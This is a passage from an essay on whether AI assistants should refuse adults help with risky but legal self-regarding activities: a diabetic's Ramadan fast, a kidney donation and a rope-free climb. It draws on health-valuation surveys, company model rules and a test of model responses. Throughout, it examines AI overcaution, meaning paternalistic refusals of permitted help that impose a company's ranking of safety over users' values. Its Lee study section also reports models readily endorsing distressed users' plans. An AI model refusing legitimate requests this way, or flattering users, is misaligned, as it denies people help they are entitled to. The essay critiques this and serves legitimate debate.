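Some of the chronically ill patients interviewed for *Reporting and valuing one's own health* would not give up any years of life for better health because they already considered their lives good. Others wanted to see their children grow up. One, who had grandchildren, thought it would be "very egoistic" to take a shorter life in better health. The patients who mentioned family wanted to live long for their families' sake, so their answers don't show that they would put survival above their families if the two conflicted.

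Religion is another common reason. Stalmeier and Roudijk counted only studies in which religion had a statistically significant effect. In all but one of these, believers gave up fewer years than other people, but leaving out the other studies probably makes the pattern look more regular than it is. Some respondents regard life as a gift from God that they have a duty to preserve, or think that its length is for God to decide. Stalmeier and Roudijk suggest that thinking about death makes people defend their culture's values, including prolonging life, but they concede that nobody has proved this link.

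*Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* (Barry, Hobbins and colleagues, 2018) describes more mixed findings. Poles who believed in an afterlife were less willing to give up years of life, but a Dutch study found no such effect. In the United Arab Emirates, 81 per cent of 119 Muslim respondents said their beliefs had influenced their answers somewhat or heavily. Barry and colleagues' own sample was 160 people in Ireland, nearly all of them Catholic. Those who accepted euthanasia for a painful, incurable disease were more likely to rate some states as worse than death. Weekly churchgoers were less likely to accept euthanasia, but more than 40 per cent of them still accepted it.

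Faith therefore leads some people to hold on to every month of life, and led Rosa Pindo Mulla to refuse blood that doctors thought she needed to survive. The same person might think it wrong to shorten his life to be rid of his diabetes, because he believes God decides when he dies, and still fast with diabetes because he believes God commands it. A company that cited such people as evidence that survival comes first would be relying on a religious view that many of its users reject and that does not always put survival first.

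Other people refuse to trade because, as Taylor would expect, they will not weigh their most important good against the rest. In *Understanding what matters to metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC) patients*, a survey of 160 men with advanced cancer, the average patient would give up 4.6 months of survival to go from severe fatigue to none. But some would not compromise on their top priority, whatever they could get in return.

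People can also refuse a trade because they object to the question. In *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, researchers asked people to exchange years of life for income, and many refused. The researchers could not tell which refusals reflected real preferences and which were objections to the exercise. Fewer people refused when they could give up quality of life instead of years, so at least some refusals depended on how the researchers set up the choice.

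### From better health to faith and adventure

The income study is unusual in offering people something other than health. Most of this research concerns trades between the length of a life and its quality, and provides little evidence about what people would give up to fulfil a religious duty or reach a summit. A woman who would not give up a week of life to be rid of her arthritis might still risk her life to save a stranger. The surveys are good evidence that people differ in how they weigh life against health. They make it likely that people would disagree at least as much about fasting or climbing, because there they also disagree about the value of what they would gain.

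The trades are also hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to them. Respondents were also speaking only for themselves, and a patient who would give up no more than a month may still think another patient is entitled to give up eleven months. None of these surveys asked people whether someone else should hold them to their answers, so even the most cautious respondents have not endorsed protective refusals.

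Even if people agreed much more closely, a popular ranking would not necessarily be neutral. Averaging people's answers may be a fair way to set a public budget, as MacKay argues. But if 95 people in 100 thought no ascent was worth a 1 per cent risk of death, an assistant that refused to help the other five for that reason would be applying the majority's view of climbing to people who do not hold it.

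### Guessing what somebody else would choose

The fasting man, the donor and the climber have all told the assistant how they rank their health. Many users will not have said, and an assistant that refuses such a user for safety reasons is guessing that they would put safety first. Doctors have studied guesses like this for decades, because relatives often have to choose treatment for patients who cannot speak.

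The usual test is to ask a patient what they would want in an imagined emergency, then separately ask a relative to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 such pairs and found that the predictions were right 68 per cent of the time. Representatives chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not help. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much more accurate predictions.

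A high accuracy score can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 patients to choose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and asked each patient's representative to predict the choice. The representatives were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The representatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

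An assistant that assumes everyone puts safety first could likewise be right about most users but wrong about people like the climber, who are the most likely to ask for help with something dangerous.

People also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners had said. Depending on the question, 35 to 81 per cent got the answer exactly right. Nearly 30 per cent were wrong about whether their partner thought it important to use every available treatment. Yet more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The most confident did somewhat better than the least confident, but still made many mistakes.

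These mistakes go in both directions. The people who spoke for Tsevat's patients tended to overestimate how much time the patients would give up, and a fifth of them were wrong by at least three months in the year. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which representatives chose more aggressive treatment than the patients wanted. So an assistant can't correct its guesses simply by leaning towards survival.

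Professionals are not clearly better than relatives at predicting patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the treatment orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30 per cent of the time. The mismatches were not necessarily all bad guesses, since some staff may never have asked. Meier and colleagues report that relatives, despite their errors, may still predict a patient's wishes better than doctors do.

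Some researchers hope that AI could use patients' messages and other digital traces to predict what they would want. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if those traces contain good evidence of a patient's values, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the system will at best fall back on what similar people tend to want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is more hopeful, but acknowledges that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' wishes as well as their representatives do. About 30 per cent of patients also change their minds unpredictably, which would be a problem for any system.

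Relatives have to guess when the patient cannot answer. Tsevat and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask very old patients directly, and most of the patients they could interview completed the time trade-off while in hospital. Someone well enough to ask an assistant for a climbing plan can usually say what the climb is worth to them.

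## Company rules and model tests: refusals by AI assistants

A climber can explain to an AI assistant what an ascent is worth, but the company that trained the assistant has largely decided in advance whether the explanation will change the answer. Most arguments about overriding people like the climber concern governments and hospitals, so some of them may not apply to an AI assistant.

### How an assistant differs from a government

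A government that bans climbing without a rope can fine a climber who ignores the ban. An assistant's refusal to help plan such a climb is milder, so a company needs less justification for refusing than a government needs for a ban, but the refusal also protects climbers less. If they can easily get the same plan elsewhere, refusing does them little harm and little good. If they can't, it may keep more of them off the route, but it is then more like a ban. A refusal can keep a particular climber alive only by preventing the ascent, so a defender who says it does this can't also say that it barely restricts that climber.

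A private company may also take sides where a government may not, but this freedom doesn't make its refusals neutral. A church could offer an assistant that encourages fasting, and a climbing club could offer one that treats rope-free climbing as a fine way to spend a life. Nobody would expect either to be neutral. Users also can't always escape a restrictive assistant by switching. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, gives businesses that build on those models wide latitude, partly because OpenAI trusts that overly restrictive businesses will be "less competitive in an open market". Such competition protects users less if the largest companies all refuse the same requests.

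Governments can require climbers to pass a test or show a permit. An assistant usually has only what the user types, which may be false, so it has more reason to worry that someone asking about a climb is sixteen or has never climbed. Not knowing a user's values calls for a different response. Rawls would let us rely on what people generally want when we don't know someone's preferences, and OpenAI similarly tells its models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". In both cases, the assumption no longer applies once the person says what they want. Unlike a helmet law, which treats every motorcyclist alike, an assistant can also ask how often a climber has done the route on a rope before it answers.

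The last difference is scale. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. A doctor who thinks the Ramadan fast is foolish affects one clinic's patients, while a company that trains the same opinion into an assistant affects Muslims in every country who use it. This wider reach strengthens the case for neutrality.

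A small risk multiplied by millions of users becomes a large number of deaths, but scale also multiplies what users gain by taking the risk. If a million people each gave a kidney at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about 100 of them would die and a million kidneys would be donated. The number of users therefore can't by itself show that they should avoid the risk, or that an assistant should refuse to help them take it.

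### What OpenAI tells its models about dangerous requests

OpenAI's rules treat self-harm separately from other physical danger. A model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and no user can override this rule. In OpenAI's examples, one user asks for painless ways to commit suicide, and another has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model should withhold the information and offer support. If a user hates their body and wants to starve in secret, the model should respond with sympathy and suggest alternatives. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* sets similar aims for users in distress, including calming the situation and guiding them to real-world help. These rules exist because the user is vulnerable, and that vulnerability is absent from the three standing requests.

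But OpenAI wants the same supportive approach whenever the context strongly suggests "a credible risk to the user's safety or life", even if the user has not mentioned suicide. Taken literally, this covers the climber, but the examples that follow are veiled hints of suicide, so a model that offered the climber a crisis line would probably be misapplying the rule.

Another rule that users can't override covers ordinary physical danger. Models should avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong. When a user asks about something that may injure or kill, the model should consider how great the risk is and how much knowledge or skill the user needs to reduce it.

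OpenAI illustrates this with two video calls. In one, a user points to a chainsaw and asks how it works. The model should assume the user is a beginner and recommend professional guidance. In the other, a user asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. The model should say that the grip looks loose and suggest a video on handling knives. If it only recommends professional guidance, as it should for the chainsaw, OpenAI counts that as refusing to be helpful.

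OpenAI also tells models not to be judgmental in such cases, and to admit that they lack expertise, suggest precautions and offer general advice. This is closer to cautious help than to refusal, although a climber who asked for a training plan and got only general advice might still see it as a refusal.

A third rule, which forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that "could harm people or property", could justify refusing almost anything. If "people" includes the user, the rule covers every climbing plan, with or without a rope, as well as driving lessons. OpenAI's examples are biological threats, bombs and methamphetamine, so it presumably means something narrower.

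Other parts of the Model Spec favour letting users decide. A model may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while remaining "respectful of the user's final decisions". OpenAI says it prefers to make as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to avoid paternalism. On medical questions, it wants models to give information without definitive advice that should come from a professional. That rule lets a model discuss meals and warning signs with the man who wants to fast.

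OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 revision added a rule that models should refuse to take part in "dangerous activities" with users aged 13 to 17, and an August 2026 revision covered topics such as teenagers' relationships with assistants and questions based on false premises. The notes list no change to the rules on adults and physical danger. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also reports clearer protections for children and teenagers. Since OpenAI added a rule about dangerous activities specifically for teenagers, it probably doesn't regard all such activities as off limits for adults.

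### Google's and Anthropic's rules

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are much shorter. Gemini should not produce anything that would "encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm". The examples are instructions for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, guides to building weapons, and advice on buying illegal drugs. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), addressed to users, also lists self-harm under dangerous or illegal activities.

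None of these examples resembles a legal sport or an organ donation, and a training plan does not make a fall certain. But Google describes the weapons and drugs as activities that "might" cause harm, a much looser standard than "would". Someone could cite "might" to argue that Gemini should refuse the climber, or "would" to argue that it should help.

Google says context matters and mentions educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses, but not a user's religious or personal reasons. The list isn't meant to be complete. As written, though, it gives a film-maker who asks how people train to climb without ropes a clearer claim to an answer than someone who wants to climb that way.

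Anthropic addresses self-regarding risk more directly in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Under it, when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude must weigh their welfare against their autonomy and should generally err on the side of autonomy. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, but the guidance still favors the user's choice, as does the specification in *SIGMA*, under which an assistant explains the risks and then respects what the user decides.

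| Rule | Main concern | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on self-harm | Distress and danger to life | Withhold the means and offer support |
| OpenAI on physical danger | Size of the risk and the user's skill | Suggest precautions and give general advice |
| OpenAI on medical questions | Need for professional judgment | Give information and suggest a professional |
| Google on dangerous activities | Real-world harm | Avoid producing the material |
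| Anthropic on legal activities dangerous only to the user | Welfare and autonomy | Generally favour autonomy |

None of these companies gives the reason the four-step defence relies on, which is that health is useful for any plan of life. Some of their reasons have nothing to do with the user's good. For example, one of the three goals behind the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", and the four-step defence doesn't cover a refusal made for that reason.

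OpenAI's rule on physical danger and Google's guidelines both address how bad the danger is, and OpenAI's also addresses the user's skill. Neither mentions what the user hopes to gain, which anyone deciding whether to take a risk has to weigh against the danger.

Any fixed limit on risk contains a hidden assumption about how much pilgrimages, rescues and mountain climbs can be worth. Suppose a company told its assistant to refuse help with anything that carried more than a 1 per cent risk of death, whatever the purpose. To justify this rule by its users' own values, the company would have to assume that no such purpose was worth more than about 1.01 per cent of the rest of a user's life, according to the earlier formula for goals that only a survivor can enjoy. OpenAI and Google set no such figure.

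### What tests of assistants have measured

Models don't always follow their developers' rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. The Model Spec covers many topics, from honesty to writing style, so an overall score would not show how often a model refuses requests that endanger only the user.

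Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, came closer to testing this. On 5 March 2026, Lee ran 900 short conversations with Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1. In each, the user first said that the day had been so hard it felt like dying, then complained that people treated them as past their prime at thirty. In the final message, the user asked for a luxury item that would impress people, asked where to meet somebody famous, or asked how to lose weight. Users who asked about losing weight added that they were considering appetite suppressants and perhaps cosmetic surgery.

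Lee recorded whether each answer supported the user's plan as a way of solving the problem:

| Final request | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury item | 0 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Famous partner | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Weight loss, including medicine and surgery | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Claude held back on all three requests, though only the last involved much physical risk. Buying a handbag isn't physically dangerous, so Claude must have been responding to something else, most likely the user's distress. GPT supported the plan involving medicine and surgery more often than it supported buying a luxury item. We would expect neither pattern from an assistant that refuses in order to protect health.

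Claude's scores do not mean that it refused every time, because Lee also gave a zero to answers that turned the user towards other sources of self-worth, or that discussed the item without endorsing it as a status symbol. The settings kept random variation to a minimum, so the hundred conversations in each group were nearly identical, and we can learn little from them about how a hundred different users would fare. Every user was distressed, so the test can't show what a calm user would have heard. Claude's caution is therefore compatible with Anthropic's instruction to favour autonomy, which may apply less strongly to a distressed user.

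No published test appears to have changed a user's reason for taking a risk while keeping the risk itself the same. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could start with the climber's request and change one detail at a time:

| Detail that changes | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| The chance of a fatal fall | The assistant responds to the size of the danger |
| The climber's experience | It responds to the user's ability to manage danger |
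| Signs of distress | It responds to vulnerability |
| A carefully considered reason for the climb | It responds to how the user ranks goods |
| A well-known religious reason in place of an obscure one | It responds to how familiar the reason is |

The last comparison would be especially useful for judging neutrality. If an assistant helped a Muslim fast during Ramadan but refused to help someone keep an equally risky fast because of a private vow, it would be favouring an established religion over a conception of the good that few people share. Refusing both would be consistent, but putting health above both duties would still need a justification.

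### Assistants designed to look after their users

Some researchers want assistants to take more responsibility for how users' lives go. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, people such as doctors or lawyers who have a legal duty to act in a client's best interests. Erickson's assistant would be an adviser, not "a moral authority". It would refuse to give advice on self-harm, but could tell an adult about vaping, tobacco or gambling and warn of the dangers.

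Erickson admits that it is hard to say which harms the assistant should prevent. He suggests considering whether a harm is sudden or gradual, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects anybody else. The climber's possible death is sudden and severe, which separates it from the damage done by vaping. But all four considerations describe the harm, so the proposal, like OpenAI's and Google's rules, leaves out the person's reasons for taking the risk. Two equally skilled climbers would get the same answer even if one had wanted to climb the route for twenty years and the other was climbing it only because of a lost bet.

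Erickson's account weakens one possible defence of protective refusals, that death can't be in a client's best interests. He accepts that people's interests depend partly on their culture, and the fiduciaries he gives as examples don't have the final say over their clients. A doctor has a fiduciary duty to a patient who refuses blood, but the European judges in Rosa Pindo Mulla's case expected doctors to respect a clear refusal from a competent patient.

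The proposal would also make some refusals more honest, because fiduciaries have to disclose conflicts of interest. If a fiduciary assistant refused the climber mainly because its company feared a lawsuit, it would have to say so instead of presenting the refusal as concern for the climber's safety.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, worry that companies train assistants to please users in the moment. They want every provider to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users could ask the assistant to carry out tasks, think alongside them or challenge them like a coach. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would state its aims, give reasons when it disagreed, and let the user overrule it. A climber who chose the coach might face hard questions about the ascent but would still decide whether to climb.

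Their comparison with a parent who won't hand over candy whenever a child asks is less helpful, since an assistant may not overrule an adult the way a parent may overrule a child. Measuring success is also difficult. Anderson and colleagues suggest looking at whether users regret their choices less and make progress towards their goals. But a survey of regret about dangerous climbs would reach only the survivors, who might be happy with their choice. The assistant could wrongly learn from their answers that encouraging people to climb without ropes improves their well-being.

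In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want AI to help people flourish. They describe avoiding harm as "justifiable regardless of the values at stake", which is close to the defence of protective refusals as neutral. The claim is plausible when the harm would fall on an unwilling victim, since nearly any set of values gives a reason to prevent that. But when a competent adult has chosen a risk for the sake of something else, people with different values disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

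The same paper warns that building AI to promote flourishing can turn into paternalism. It distinguishes guidance that users have agreed to from goals that somebody else imposes on them. A climber who signs up for an assistant that will try to talk them out of solo climbs has agreed to guidance, but one who just asks an ordinary assistant for a training plan has not.

Another danger is that users come to adopt an assistant's values as their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs, lead them to value judgments that were not really theirs, or prompt them to act against their own values. For each of these harms, fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.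 The researchers argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, "however well-intentioned" it is.

By this standard, how an assistant refuses matters. If it simply declines to write the plan, the climber's values stay as they were, although the climb is harder to prepare for. If it adds that no summit is worth a life, it may persuade somebody who trusts it too much. An assistant that praises every bold plan can also push people into choices that aren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with at least moderate potential for this kind of harm more positively than usual. A company therefore can't assume that help serves users well just because they like it.

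### The argument from unknown users

A company has a better argument for refusing than the claim that health is useful for any plan. It has to write one rule for everybody who asks for help with a certain climb, and it often can't tell which of them have misjudged the danger. A skilled climber who is refused can look for help elsewhere, but if the assistant helps a beginner who then falls, nobody can undo the mistake. So perhaps the assistant should refuse everyone, to protect those who would be worse off, by their own values, if they climbed.

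With this argument, the company can measure each user's gain or loss by that user's own values, without deciding what climbing is worth. That makes the argument more neutral than the four-step defence. Whether it succeeds depends on how many users have misjudged the danger and by how much.

Take the earlier climber, for whom the rest of life is worth 100 and the ascent would add 5. At a 1 per cent risk of death, going is worth 3.95 more than staying at home. Suppose that other users have the same values and think they face the same risk, but lack the skill, so that their real risk is 10 per cent. They would be 5.5 worse off by going. Let s be the share of users who have misjudged the risk, and suppose that a refusal keeps everybody at home. Refusing does more good than plain help if

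5.5s > 3.95(1 − s),

which means that s must be above about 42 per cent. If the unskilled users' real risk is 50 per cent, going makes them 47.5 worse off, and the threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

But the assistant can do something between refusing and handing over a plan. Suppose that a blunt warning and a few questions about experience would turn away four-fifths of the users who have misjudged the risk, and none of the skilled climbers. Refusing would then have to do better than this:

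| Real risk to users who have misjudged it | Share needed for refusal to beat plain help | Share needed for refusal to beat help with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 78% |
| 50% | 8% | 29% |

These numbers are only illustrations, and they favour refusal by assuming that everyone who is refused stays at home. If some users go anyway, without the safety advice a good plan would include, the shares need to be higher to justify refusal. Even so, if a company found that a third of the people asking for such plans were beginners with an even chance of dying, and that warnings worked no better than in the example, it should refuse unless it had a better way to identify skilled climbers.

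The company would need evidence for that. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, which is far below any of these thresholds. But that figure covers every kind of conversation, and people who ask about climbing without a rope may be different. A stable person can also overestimate how well they climb. The company would have to study the requests it actually receives.

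The argument also adds up different people's gains and losses, which not everybody accepts. Scanlon's method compares individual burdens. It was little use when both burdens fell on one climber, but here they fall on different people. A beginner's death is a greater burden than a skilled climber's lost ascent, so Scanlon's method might favour refusal at a lower threshold. The skilled climber could reply that the beginner only had to answer a few questions honestly. A user who invents ten years of climbing experience to get a training plan mainly endangers themselves.

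If the company refuses a skilled climber because beginners send the same request, it does so for other people's sake. The refusal may be fair, but for that climber it is not a protective refusal, and telling the climber "this is for your own safety" would be untrue. Once the company has good evidence that a particular user understands the danger and has the skill to face it, the company has much less reason under this argument to refuse that user.

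### The three requests under each kind of answer

If an assistant refuses to help the man with diabetes because the fast might put him in hospital, it ranks his health above what he believes he owes God. The assistant's uncertainty about who is asking is a weak reason to refuse, because many patients fast whatever anyone advises, and a careless patient needs to know the warning signs at least as much as a careful one. The companies' medical rules don't require refusal either. OpenAI allows medical information, and Google's rule against contradicting medical consensus doesn't rule out help, since the Ramadan guidance for doctors already covers patients who fast against advice.

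The best answer for the man who wants to fast is help along with warnings that stick to facts. He wants to get through the month safely, so it is useful to tell him the blood-sugar reading at which he should break his fast, but not that no duty is worth a trip to hospital. Leaving out the medical dangers would serve him badly even by his own values. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in an example about a business plan for a tobacco company, where the model should mention the heavy regulation but not begin by questioning the ethics of the business.

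Refusing to help the kidney donor is the hardest refusal to defend. Whatever an assistant tells her, she will be screened before the operation and a surgeon can still turn her away, so a mistake about an unknown user is unlikely to be fatal. Plain help is almost enough for her, because an accurate account of the tests, the surgery and the recovery already includes the risks. A dramatic warning could mislead her about a risk of death below 1 in 10,000, and OpenAI lists "selective emphasis" as one way a model can improperly steer a user.

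The case for refusing the climber is stronger. Beginners can overestimate themselves, no surgeon will check them before they start, and a fall would almost certainly kill them. An assistant may also be a poor judge of this kind of climbing. It can't feel whether a hold is loose or see the climber tire, and an error in a convincing plan could be fatal. Someone who declines to give advice because they aren't competent isn't ranking safety above climbing, and a good running coach might turn the climber away for the same reason. But to use this reason honestly, a company would have to apply it to other advice that would be just as dangerous if wrong, such as a plan for a cave dive, and drop it if its models became good enough.

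Neither reason applies to most of a training plan. Building finger strength and endurance is ordinary training, and rehearsing every move on a rope is the kind of less restrictive alternative that Dworkin would prefer to a refusal. An assistant can help with both, ask about the climber's experience, and say plainly that it can't judge whether the climber is ready to climb without a rope.

Helping without asking any questions would be careless towards beginners, and a skilled climber loses very little by answering a few. But if the climber answers them well and the assistant still refuses on the grounds that the climber would be better off at home, the company is relying on its own view of what the ascent is worth.
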